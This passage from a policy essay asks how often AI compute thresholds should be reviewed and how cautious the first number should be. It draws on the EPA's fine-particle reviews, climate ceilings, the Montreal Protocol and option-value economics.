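Suppose the right threshold changes by a factor of a each year, and officials correct it every n years. Just before each correction, the threshold is wrong by a factor of a^n. The main estimates of how fast the compute needed for a given ability falls run from about threefold to tenfold a year, which gives these errors:

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Error after 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years |
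|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3 | 9 | 243 |
| 6-fold | 6 | 36 | 7,776 |
| 10-fold | 10 | 100 | 100,000 |

The estimated concentration that gives 2 °C of warming changes far more slowly. The IPCC's best estimate of climate sensitivity rose from 2.5 °C in 1995 to 3 °C in 2021, which lowers that concentration from about 484 to 441 ppm, or by 9 per cent. A compute threshold that should fall threefold a year would need to fall by the same percentage in about a month.

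The 550 ppm ceiling was already wrong when the ministers adopted it, so one early review could have removed most of the error, and the next could have waited a decade. A compute threshold needs an early review for the same reason, but also needs frequent reviews afterwards.

The same arithmetic gives the longest acceptable interval between reviews. If a regulator can tolerate a threshold that is wrong by a factor of ten, the gap between the European and American numbers, it can wait about two years at the threefold rate and one year at the tenfold rate. If the evidence is already six months old when a new number takes effect, a threshold reviewed yearly can be wrong by a factor of 5 at the threefold rate and 32 at the tenfold rate. These errors are upper limits for a threshold that tracks a danger. Heim and Koessler point out that better defences may mean such a threshold should fall more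 slowly than efficiency improves.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) recommends reviewing compute rules at least every year, because they can become too strict as well as too loose. It recommends that reviewers check the numbers, the methods for detecting violations, and whether the rules are achieving their goals. Yearly review is about the minimum the table supports. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) also calls for regular updates to the standards for counting operations, but doesn't propose an interval. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that the EU's Act has no automatic formula, and cites a recommendation to raise the threshold to 10^26 and add periodic reviews.

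### The five-year reviews of American air standards

American air pollution law has a long record of scheduled review. The Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set national limits on six common pollutants, at levels that protect public health with "an adequate margin of safety". In 1977 Congress required the EPA to review every limit by the end of 1980 and every five years after that. A committee of independent scientists advises the head of the EPA, who must explain any important departure from its advice.

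The EPA was late from the start. GAO's *Air Quality Standards* (1986), a report by Congress's auditors, found that the EPA had reviewed only one limit by the 1980 deadline. It finished two more reviews four years late and was still working on the other three. For airborne particles such as soot and dust, nine reviews were due between 1980 and 2020. The EPA completed five, in 1987, 1997, 2006, 2012 and 2020, on average a little over eight years apart.

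McCarthy (2007), in *Air Quality Standards and Sound Science*, a briefing for Congress, blames the late reviews on too few resources, inadequate drafts, competing demands on managers and sometimes a lack of political will. *The EPA's Dereliction of Duty*, a study by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favours less regulation, looked at more than 1,000 other Clean Air Act deadlines, for sources such as factories and power stations. The EPA missed 84 per cent of those with a fixed date, by an average of 4.3 years.

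The deadlines still had some force, because citizens can sue the agency for missing them. McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, found that several reviews began only after lawsuits led to court orders. But when a court orders a review, the Administrator still chooses the number.

The limit on fine particles, those up to 2.5 micrometres across, shows what the reviews achieved. It applies to the yearly average, in micrograms per cubic metre of air:

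| Year | Limit | How the decision came about |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 15 | Scheduled review, which set the first limit for fine particles |
| 2006 | 15 | Scheduled review; the Administrator rejected the scientists' advice to lower it |
| 2012 | 12 | Scheduled review |
| 2020 | 12 | Scheduled review; the scientists disagreed |
| 2024 | 9 | Revision outside the schedule |

After the 2006 decision, the science committee wrote to the Administrator that the limit did not protect public health with an adequate margin of safety. About ten weeks later, the EPA gave political appointees an early role in choosing which studies to consider and ended the committee's role in approving the staff's policy paper. McCarthy reports that the agency justified these changes as a way to meet the five-year deadline. A schedule can therefore put pressure on the independent part of a review, especially when the agency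 is already late.

In 2020 the Administrator kept the limit at 12, citing uncertainty in the studies. President Biden took office a month later, and the agency reopened the question without waiting for the next scheduled review. The committee assessed newer studies, and its members all agreed that 12 was too high but differed on how far to lower it. The government and the evidence had both changed, so it is hard to know how much each contributed to the new limit of 9.

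Industry groups and several states challenged the EPA's new limit in court, and in November 2025 the EPA, by then under President Trump, asked the court to cancel it. The agency argued that a revision outside the five-year cycle needed the same "thorough review" as one inside it. The court upheld the limit in June 2026. Its opinion, reproduced in FindLaw's *Kentucky v. Environmental Protection Agency*, describes the five-year duty as an "action-forcing device" that doesn't stop the agency from acting sooner. Vargas (2026), in *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA’s 2024 Fine Particulate Matter Standard*, expects the ruling to help the EPA respond faster to new science.

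*PM2.5 violations after D.C. Circuit ruling* (Jones, 2026) reports that the limit of 9 was still in force in mid-November 2026, while business groups and 25 states were asking the Supreme Court to hear the case. But the EPA has yet to decide which parts of the country exceed the limit. It missed its February deadline for doing so, and a federal judge ordered it to finish by 6 February 2027 (*Alliance of Nurses for Healthy Environments v. Zeldin*, ELR, 2026). The agency started the process in October but said it didn't think the limit should be implemented.

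The reviews were often late, but they still did some good. The 2006 decision to keep the limit at 15 lasted only until the next review. Successive reviews also improved the proxy. The EPA first measured nearly all the dust in the air, switched in 1987 to particles small enough to inhale, and added fine particles in 1997. McCray and colleagues doubt that this would have happened as readily without required reviews. Reviewers of an AI threshold should likewise be free to ask whether compute is still the right thing to measure.

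Late reviews also left the limit less out of date than they would leave an AI threshold. The limit fell by 40 per cent in 27 years, or about 2 per cent a year, so an eight-year gap leaves it about 15 per cent too high. That matters for public health, but a compute threshold that should fall threefold a year would be too high by a factor of more than 6,000 after the same gap.

### Why most promised reviews change little

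McCray and colleagues studied how often American regulators update old rules as knowledge improves. They use the term "planned adaptation" for programmes in which a regulator commits in advance to re-examine a rule and gathers new evidence for the review. Five of the 32 review programmes they examined qualified: those for air quality limits, aircraft safety, drug safety, human nutrition and animal nutrition.

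Six of the rejected programmes were promises to review rules every two, three or five years, and the researchers couldn't confirm that anyone had kept them. Others gathered evidence without using it. The federal highway safety agency published a series of studies on how its past rules had worked, but staff knew of no case where the agency had used them to adjust a rule.

Regulators showed little enthusiasm for promoting planned adaptation. Officials said their budgets for writing new rules were already stretched, and an agency that changes its mind can look weak or easily swayed. It's also harder to make a company obey a rule that may soon disappear. Where planned adaptation existed, Congress or another outside body usually imposed it. A voluntary promise by the European Commission to review its 10^25 threshold would therefore be less reliable than a legal duty.

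All five programmes also separate the people who assess the evidence from those who change the rule. This protects the assessment from political pressure, but the separation works only if somebody has to act on the findings. California has separated the two roles for its compute definition but does not require legislators to respond.

A review date also creates demand for research. If everyone treats a number as settled, funders have little reason to pay for studies of whether it's right. Before the later particle reviews, Congress gave the EPA more research money than it had asked for, and scientists planned a ten-year programme around the questions reviewers would have to answer. A compute threshold needs similar research, especially tests of models just below it.

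Regular reviews depend on steady funding. Scientific panels used to update America's recommended daily allowances of vitamins and other nutrients about every five years. When their core funding ended in 1995, each review needed its own sponsors, and the regular cycle lapsed. IRGC's *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation* (2018) summarises a 2016 conference that extended the idea of planned adaptation to newer technologies, including self-driving cars and synthetic biology.

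### Waiting for an event

Aircraft safety shows how well event-driven review can work. The National Transportation Safety Board keeps teams ready to investigate every American civil aviation accident, and recommends changes to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft. Congress made the board independent in 1975, after cargo doors failed on some DC-10 airliners and critics accused the FAA, among others, of resisting the board's recommendations. McCray and colleagues report that the board had issued well over 10,000 recommendations across all forms of transport, more than 80 per cent of which the responsible authorities had carried out.

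Event-driven review is fast and puts the effort where something has gone wrong. The speed is attractive for AI, which can change a lot in a year. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute sharply raised its estimate of how fast AI hacking abilities grow, but a regulator on a yearly cycle might not have considered the new figure until the following winter.

The weakness of event-triggered reviews is that somebody has to see an event. Aviation has accidents and near misses often enough for investigators to learn from them, and even the worst crash leaves the rest of the system working. An AI catastrophe might happen without smaller accidents first. A threshold can also be wrong without any event to reveal it. The 550 ppm ceiling was wrong while the IPCC's range for climate sensitivity stayed the same.

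The AI Act tells the Commission to update its threshold "when necessary", which is so vague that the Commission can always reply that it isn't necessary yet. A stronger rule would list in advance the events that trigger a review, such as a model below the threshold passing a standard test for a dangerous ability, a serious incident involving such a model, or a doubling of the best estimate of yearly efficiency gains. The regulator would also need investigators on its staff before the event, as the safety board has.

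The power to reopen a threshold at any time can serve either side, and in practice an election may trigger the review. Bracewell (2026), a law firm, notes that the June ruling may also make it easier for the current EPA to revisit air limits without the usual analysis.

### Letting a formula move the number

Heim and Koessler distinguish a fixed value that regulators update from a dynamic value that moves by rule. A dynamic value might stay at a tenth of the highest training compute of any model.

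A formula can change the threshold on time even if officials are busy, short of money or opposed to the change. If it uses a fixed yearly rate, developers can also work out the threshold years ahead. The air limits did not change automatically, so when the EPA missed a deadline, the old limit stayed in force and anyone who preferred it gained from the delay.

But a formula with a fixed rate contains a forecast. If it lowers a threshold by a factor of b each year when the right factor is a, the threshold is wrong by a factor of (a/b)^n after n years, on one side or the other. Suppose lawmakers chose 5.5-fold a year, which is midway between threefold and tenfold in terms of ratios. If the true rate lay anywhere in that range, and the starting number was right, the errors would be at most:

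| | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number | 10 | 100 | 100,000 |
| Number that falls 5.5-fold a year | 1.8 | 3.3 | 20 |

Even a rough formula therefore tracks an ability much better than a fixed number does, though it still needs correcting after five years. The true rate may also lie outside the range, since the published estimates have wide error bars.

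A formula tied to the largest training run needs no forecast, but it makes each developer's duties depend on how much compute its rivals use. Neither kind of formula adjusts for better defences or for a new training method that changes what a given amount of compute can produce. For such reasons, Heim and Koessler think regulators should be able to adjust even a threshold that a formula already updates.

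### Objections to yearly review

A year is probably too long to wait between reviews of capability tests and safeguards. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after its first warning about the model, and event-driven reviews have to cover cases like that. Reviewing the compute threshold more often would help less than one might expect. At the tenfold annual rate, a fixed threshold drifts by a factor of only 1.8 in three months, while Epoch AI's interval for the rate runs from 2-fold to 50-fold a year. Quarterly reviewers would spend much of their time reacting to noise in the estimates.

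A more serious objection is that every review invites lobbying. Jenner & Block's *NAAQS* (2026), a law firm's account of the air limits, describes the reviews as politicised because so much money depends on the result. The timing can also be political. E&E News' *Pruitt goal for reg reviews a bridge too far for EPA* reports that critics suspected the first Trump administration of wanting to finish its reviews before the president's term ended. McCray and colleagues speculate that public-interest groups avoid repeated reviews because companies can better afford to contest the same rule each time.

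Having no schedule doesn't prevent lobbying, though. For more than a year, companies and governments have pressed the Commission to raise its threshold, even though no review of the number is scheduled. With a known date, people with less money at least know when to take part. It also helps if independent experts publish their findings before the decision and officials have to explain any departure from them. The EPA's treatment of its scientists in 2006 shows that these protections can fail, so lobbying remains a drawback of frequent review.

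Companies also object that rule changes make planning difficult. In the full title of *U.S. Chamber Urges Supreme Court Review of EPA's Air Rule* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce complains that the rule is restricting investment in critical infrastructure. McCray and colleagues suggest that some firms would rather have a poor rule than one that keeps changing.

The objection is weaker for an AI trigger than for an air limit. A factory may operate for decades, while leading developers replace their models within months, and a developer that crosses a trigger may still release its model. The objection is stronger for a compute ceiling such as MIRI's, because lowering it could make a planned training run illegal. In both cases a regulator can give notice, for example by applying a new number only to runs that start at least six months later. But a six-month delay multiplies the error by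 between 1.7 and 3.2. A formula reduces this added error because developers already know roughly what is coming and need less notice.

### A combined design

A good design would use a formula for routine changes, correct the formula in a yearly review, and hold the review early if specified events occur. It could work as follows for the two thresholds proposed earlier, a high one that imposes full duties on models near the frontier and a low one that requires only registration and a short test.

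Both thresholds would change by default each January. The low one would fall at a rate set in law, perhaps 5.5-fold a year. The high one would move to a tenth of the largest training run, based on figures developers report to the regulator in confidence. The regulator would publish the new thresholds six months before they applied.

Before each change, an independent technical body would publish a short report on whether the rate and the numbers still made sense. The body would need the right to test a sample of models below the thresholds. The regulator would then have three months to accept the default or replace it, with reasons. If it missed the deadline, the default would take effect, so delay would no longer preserve the old number.

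Any of the listed events would start the same process early, but reviewers would consider only the question it raised. The American court accepted a similar argument about air limits, that a full review every time would keep the EPA from responding promptly. Every three years or so, a longer review would consider whether compute was still a useful proxy, which abilities society could now defend against and how much risk people were willing to accept.

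The Commission could start yearly reviews now, since it already has the power to amend its threshold. The EU's legislators would probably have to change the Act to make those reviews compulsory, or to let a default take effect when the Commission does nothing. California's annual reports could supply the evidence for a similar system there, but its legislature would have to write the formula into the statute or give an official the power to change the threshold.

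## How cautious should the first number be, and how easy should it be to loosen?

Reviews can correct a threshold later, but the first number applies until then. When the EU's environment ministers chose 550 ppm in 1996, they didn't say how likely that ceiling should be to keep warming below 2 °C. If they had, they could have followed a simple rule: choose the highest threshold at which the probability of unacceptable harm stays below a stated limit, since a stricter threshold costs more. Politicians would decide which harm is unacceptable and how much probability to accept, and scientists would calculate the threshold.

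### Choosing by probability

To apply this rule, the regulator needs to know both the best estimate and how uncertain it is. As with the climate ceiling, a limit set at the best estimate has only about even odds of being low enough. Suppose experts' best estimate is that models acquire some dangerous ability at about 10^26 training operations. The next table uses two invented probability distributions centred on that figure. In one, experts are 90 per cent sure the true figure lies between 10^25 and 10^27. In the other, their 90 per cent range is 10^24 to 10^28.

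| Accepted chance that a model just below the threshold is dangerous | Threshold with the narrow range | Threshold with the wide range |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 10% | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 5% | 10^25 | 10^24 |
| 1% | 3.9 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^23 |

At a 1 per cent limit, the wider range lowers the threshold 26-fold, although the best estimate is the same. Research that only narrows the range can therefore justify raising a threshold.

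If experts disagree, a regulator should average their probabilities rather than their estimates of the threshold. Suppose nine experts are sure that the ability takes more than 10^26 operations, and the tenth is sure that it appears at 10^24. On average, they put the chance that a model trained with 10^25 operations is dangerous at 10 per cent. A regulator that accepts only a 5 per cent chance must set the threshold at 10^24 because of one expert, so the choice of panel matters a great deal. Meinshausen handled a similar problem by publishing the lowest, mean and highest risk for each concentration.

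Sometimes experts can't supply a distribution. Raman and colleagues suggest using subjective probabilities where there is no agreed method, and aiming for "good, not perfect" thresholds that err on the side of safety. They would set the first thresholds very conservatively but leave room to change them as tests and safeguards improve. For models whose developers plan to publish the weights (parameters), they suggest a capability threshold about halfway to human-expert level.

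Raman and colleagues also describe a way to build caution into a test. Suppose a regulator won't tolerate a model that raises novices' chance of completing a simulated attack by 20 percentage points. In a trial with 50 people in each group, 10 per cent succeed without the model and 20 per cent with it. The measured increase of 10 points is below the limit, but the 95 per cent confidence interval extends to 24. Raman and colleagues would treat an interval that includes the limit as a reason to run a larger trial. With 200 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval extends only to 17 points and the model passes.

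Nobody can tell how cautious a margin such as "halfway to expert level" is. A rough probability, labelled as a judgment, gives later reviewers something to check.

### A two-period example

How much risk to accept depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose the risk from AI is steep with probability p and otherwise mild. A strict threshold causes a loss of 10 in each period it applies. A lax first threshold causes no loss if the risk is mild, but an irreversible loss of 100 if the risk is steep. After one period everyone learns which it is, and the regulator keeps or adopts the strict threshold only if the risk is steep.

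| First threshold | Cost if risk is steep | Cost if risk is mild | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 10 + 10 | 10 | 10 + 10p |
| Lax | 100 + 10 | 0 | 100p + 10p |

The two choices cost the same when p is 0.1. Above that, the regulator should start strict, even though the risk may well turn out to be mild. In general, the break-even probability is the cost of one strict period divided by the irreversible loss. Changing the assumptions moves it a long way:

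| Change to the example | Break-even probability |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| The loss is 1,000 | 1% |
| The strict threshold costs 2 per period | 2% |
| The loss is 50 | 20% |
| The loss is 100, but society can later repair 80% of it | 50% |
| The regulator can never relax the strict threshold | 18% |
| The regulator can never relax it, and there are ten periods | 53% |

If a lax trigger misses a dangerous model, somebody else may still catch it. If that happened half the time, the average loss under steep risk would be 50 and the break-even probability would be 20 per cent. But complying with a trigger is also little burden, which lowers the break-even probability again.

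Whether the loss is reversible depends partly on how a developer releases its model. Raman and colleagues point out that a company can quickly withdraw a model it runs on its own computers, but nobody can effectively recall published weights. The case for starting strict is therefore stronger for open-weight models.

### Why irreversible choices favour caution, and when they don't

The example is a simple case of a result from *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974). The economist Claude Henry published the same result that year. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) restates it using a piece of land that can be preserved or developed. Development is permanent, and the value of the land in each use becomes clear only later.

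Suppose developing a piece of land is worth 60, while preserving it will turn out to be worth either 100 or nothing, with equal chances. Someone who has to decide now will develop, since 60 is more than the average of 50. Someone who can wait to find out will preserve the land if that proves to be worth 100 and develop it otherwise, which is worth 80 on average. The extra 20 is the "option value" of waiting, before subtracting any income lost in the meantime. Option value is never negative, because a choice made with more information is on average at least as good as one made with less.

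In the threshold example, the prospect of learning can reverse the decision. If p is 15 per cent and the truth will come out after one period, starting strict costs 11.5 on average and starting lax costs 16.5. If instead only the loss itself would reveal a steep risk, a regulator that started strict would have to stay strict, at a cost of 20, so it would do better to start lax. The argument for a strict first number therefore depends on somebody doing the research and holding the review.

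Economists later questioned whether the result holds for choices of degree, such as where to put a threshold. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, argue that it usually does. Earlier work had found conditions that guarantee the result and treated it as failing whenever those conditions weren't met. Narain and colleagues show that the result can hold without them, and think the real exceptions are probably unimportant in practice.

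A bigger difficulty is that policies can also have irreversible costs. Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, imagines a pollutant that does $20 of damage per ton each year. In ten years that figure will turn out to be either $10 or $30, with equal probability. Stopping the pollution costs $2 billion and prevents an average of $2.5 billion in damage, so ordinary cost-benefit analysis favours acting now. But if the $2 billion can't be recovered, waiting ten years to learn the true damage is better by $87 million. If society can recover 90 per cent of the money by reversing the policy, acting now is better by $98 million. Acting now is also better, by $162 million, if the money can't be recovered but the pollutant disappears from the environment half as fast.

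Charles Sims, an economist at the University of Tennessee, writes that these unrecoverable costs, combined with political inflexibility, often have a larger effect than irreversible environmental damage. If so, concern about being locked into a policy can outweigh concern about the harm it is meant to prevent.

For AI, a trigger resembles Pindyck's recoverable policy because a developer can stop paying for tests and reports as soon as the threshold rises above its models. A ceiling such as MIRI's could have larger unrecoverable costs, for instance if companies abandoned half-built data centres. A strict first number is therefore easier to justify for a trigger than for a ceiling, unless the ceiling prevents much worse harm.

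### Extreme outcomes

A limit on the probability of failure treats all failures alike, so under a 2 °C limit, warming of 2.1 °C counts the same as warming of 6 °C. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argues that the worst outcomes may matter more than everything else. He averaged 22 studies of climate sensitivity and found roughly a 5 per cent chance that it exceeds 7 °C. He then allowed for gases that warming would release from frozen soils. In what he called "unbelievably crude ballpark estimates", he assumed a 5 per cent chance that doubling greenhouse gases would eventually cause more than 10 °C of warming, and a 1 per cent chance of more than 20 °C.

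Weitzman worried about "fat tails", where probabilities shrink only slowly as outcomes get worse. If each outcome is ten times as bad as the last but only half as likely, it adds five times as much to the average loss, so the average has no limit. Weitzman called a formal version of this the "dismal theorem" and concluded that analysts who leave out the tail should have to show that it doesn't matter.

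Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, replies that the theorem needs very strong assumptions. Besides fat tails, it requires people to regard losing all consumption as infinitely bad, in which case they would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however unlikely it was to hit the Earth. Nordhaus examined past economic disasters and found tails too thin for the theorem to apply. Later climate science also supports him, since the IPCC's 2021 assessment puts the top of its very likely range for climate sensitivity at 5 °C. But he agrees that rare events are sometimes extremely important.

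Nordhaus also illustrates a practical test with building codes in earthquake zones. Suppose planning for the worst earthquake in 100 years means building at least 100 metres from a fault. Planners can repeat the calculation for the worst in 1,000 years, then 10,000. If the distance barely changes, they can stop. If it keeps growing, to 200, 400 and then 1,000 metres, rare events dominate the decision.

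The invented AI thresholds with the narrow range keep falling as the accepted probability falls, from 1.7 × 10^25 at 10 per cent to 3.9 × 10^24 at 1 per cent and 1.3 × 10^24 at 0.1 per cent. A regulator can't leave the choice of probability to its technical staff, because they can't work out from test results how low it should be.

Regulators can take extreme outcomes seriously, without assuming that losses could be infinite, by setting a second limit on the chance of much worse harm. On the curve based on the IPCC's 1990 range, 474 ppm of CO2-equivalent gives an even chance of staying within 2 °C. If the ministers had also demanded no more than a 1 per cent chance of passing 4 °C, the ceiling would have fallen to about 454 ppm.

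Weitzman mentioned "runaway computer systems" as another possible catastrophe, but he was more worried about climate change than about the alternatives. He gave reasons in two cases. Astronomers know roughly how often large asteroids hit the Earth, and evolution has already tried countless combinations of genes, which makes disaster from modified crops less likely. Neither reassurance applies to advanced AI, which has no long record and no natural precedent.

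### When research misleads

The two-period example assumes that research reveals the truth. Sometimes research moves beliefs away from it, which some climate scientists call "negative learning". In the early 1980s, models of the ozone layer began to predict less loss from a given amount of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals then common in refrigerators and spray cans. According to Physics Today's *The Antarctic ozone hole*, a 1982 evaluation by the US National Academy of Sciences suggested the world would lose 5 to 9 per cent of its ozone in 100 years if CFC use kept growing at its 1977 rate. Three years later, scientists reported that October ozone levels over Antarctica had already dropped by about 30 per cent, in a part of the atmosphere where no study had predicted a loss.

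*Learning about ozone depletion* (Crutzen and Oppenheimer, 2008) warns that science can mislead policymakers in this way when researchers combine few observations with simplified models of a complex system. Research on AI risk fits that description well.

A regulator should therefore be slow to relax a threshold after one reassuring result. Suppose it starts with even odds that the risk is steep, and uses a test that always recognises mild risk but misses steep risk one time in five. After a reassuring result, the probability of steep risk is 17 per cent, above the 10 per cent break-even in the basic example. A second reassuring result lowers it to 4 per cent, but only if the two tests fail for unrelated reasons. If both would miss steep risk for the same reason, the second result adds nothing. Anthropic's early tests left out basic techniques for getting better answers from a model, so they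 could have produced the same error on any number of models.

### The case against a strict first number

Strict thresholds burden small developers most, because a test costs about the same for a developer of any size. A first threshold of 10^23 operations, for example, would have covered about ten times as many models by mid-2025 as one of 10^25, and most of them would probably have been harmless.

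A rule that covers too many harmless cases could also lose legitimacy. If a regulator accepts only a 1 per cent chance of missing a dangerous model, a model at the threshold has a 99 per cent chance of lacking the dangerous ability. Officials who read hundreds of reports and find nothing may start to skim them, and developers may begin to see the duty to report as a formality.

Critics can also argue that nobody will ever relax the number, because officials may be blamed for a disaster after they loosen a threshold but are rarely blamed for products that never appeared because it was too strict. In the two-period example, permanence raises the break-even probability from 10 to 53 per cent over ten periods.

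The American limit on fine particles has never risen, but AI rules have been less durable so far. The American reporting rule is gone, companies have loosened several of their own commitments, and most of the pressure on the EU's threshold is to raise it. The danger of a threshold becoming permanent therefore seems smaller for AI than critics might expect.

The other two objections are about the duties attached to a threshold. If the duty is light, as with the lower threshold proposed earlier, a strict first number imposes little burden and may be worth having even when steep risk is unlikely. But the regulator needs better evidence to start that low if crossing the threshold means a full assessment or a ban.

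### Three rules on loosening

Lawmakers can decide in advance how hard a threshold will be to loosen. A ratchet is a rule that lets a threshold be tightened but not loosened, or makes loosening harder. Three environmental regimes handle the problem differently:

| Regime | Review | Tightening | Loosening |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Safe Drinking Water Act | At least every six years | The EPA issues a new rule | Barred if it weakens the protection of health |
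| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer | At least every four years | Consensus, or a two-thirds vote with majorities among both richer and developing countries | No general bar, and governments can approve exemptions |
| Paris Agreement | New national pledges every five years | A country can strengthen its pledge at any time | Each new pledge is meant to go further than the last |

Congress added the drinking water rule in 1996, the year of the 550 ppm ceiling. The rule requires each revised limit to protect people's health at least as well as the old one. That leaves some room for higher limits. If new research showed that a contaminant was less toxic than scientists had thought, the EPA could argue that a higher limit protected people just as well.

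The Montreal Protocol makes it unusually easy to change the numbers. Once governments agree to adjust the limits on a chemical the treaty already covers, the change binds every member without ratification. The World Meteorological Organization's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (1998) was written to inform such decisions. The original agreement of 1987 asked richer countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. By 1992 governments had agreed to end almost all production by 1996. They later granted exemptions for hard cases, such as asthma inhalers, so they could keep the general limit.

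A ratchet without enforcement mainly makes backsliding more visible. The Paris Agreement's progression rule applies to each country's pledge but has no penalty, so a government that wants to do less can submit a weak pledge or leave altogether, as the United States has done.

### Does a ratchet suit AI?

A ratchet, which would let the number be tightened but never loosened, would suit AI badly. A threshold that tracks the leading models has to rise, and even one that tracks a dangerous ability may need to rise if defences improve or if tests show that the covered models are harmless. A ratchet would also make officials reluctant to start with a strict number, because they could never loosen it.

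The drinking water law suggests a better approach, protecting the level of safety while letting the number change. A legislature could set a maximum acceptable probability of missing a dangerous model. The regulator could then raise or lower the compute threshold as long as the probability did not exceed that maximum, which only the legislature could raise.

Raising the threshold should still require stronger evidence than lowering it, because a threshold that is too low is easy to correct. The rules could require the regulator to test models in the range it wants to exempt, using at least two methods with different weaknesses, and to publish the results. Evidence that a single model is harmless would justify exempting that model, as the AI Act already allows, but not raising the threshold for everyone.

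Even a good record gives limited assurance. If a regulator tests 30 models chosen at random from some range and finds none dangerous, it can be 95 per cent confident only that fewer than about 10 per cent of such models are dangerous. Lowering that figure to 1 per cent would take about 300 models, roughly nine times the number Epoch AI lists as probably above 10^25 FLOP. The regulator would therefore also need to understand something about why the models were harmless, for example because they lacked a skill that every attack requires. It would have to update the evidence as training became more efficient. It could relax duties first for models that developers can withdraw, and keep the stricter threshold for those with published weights.
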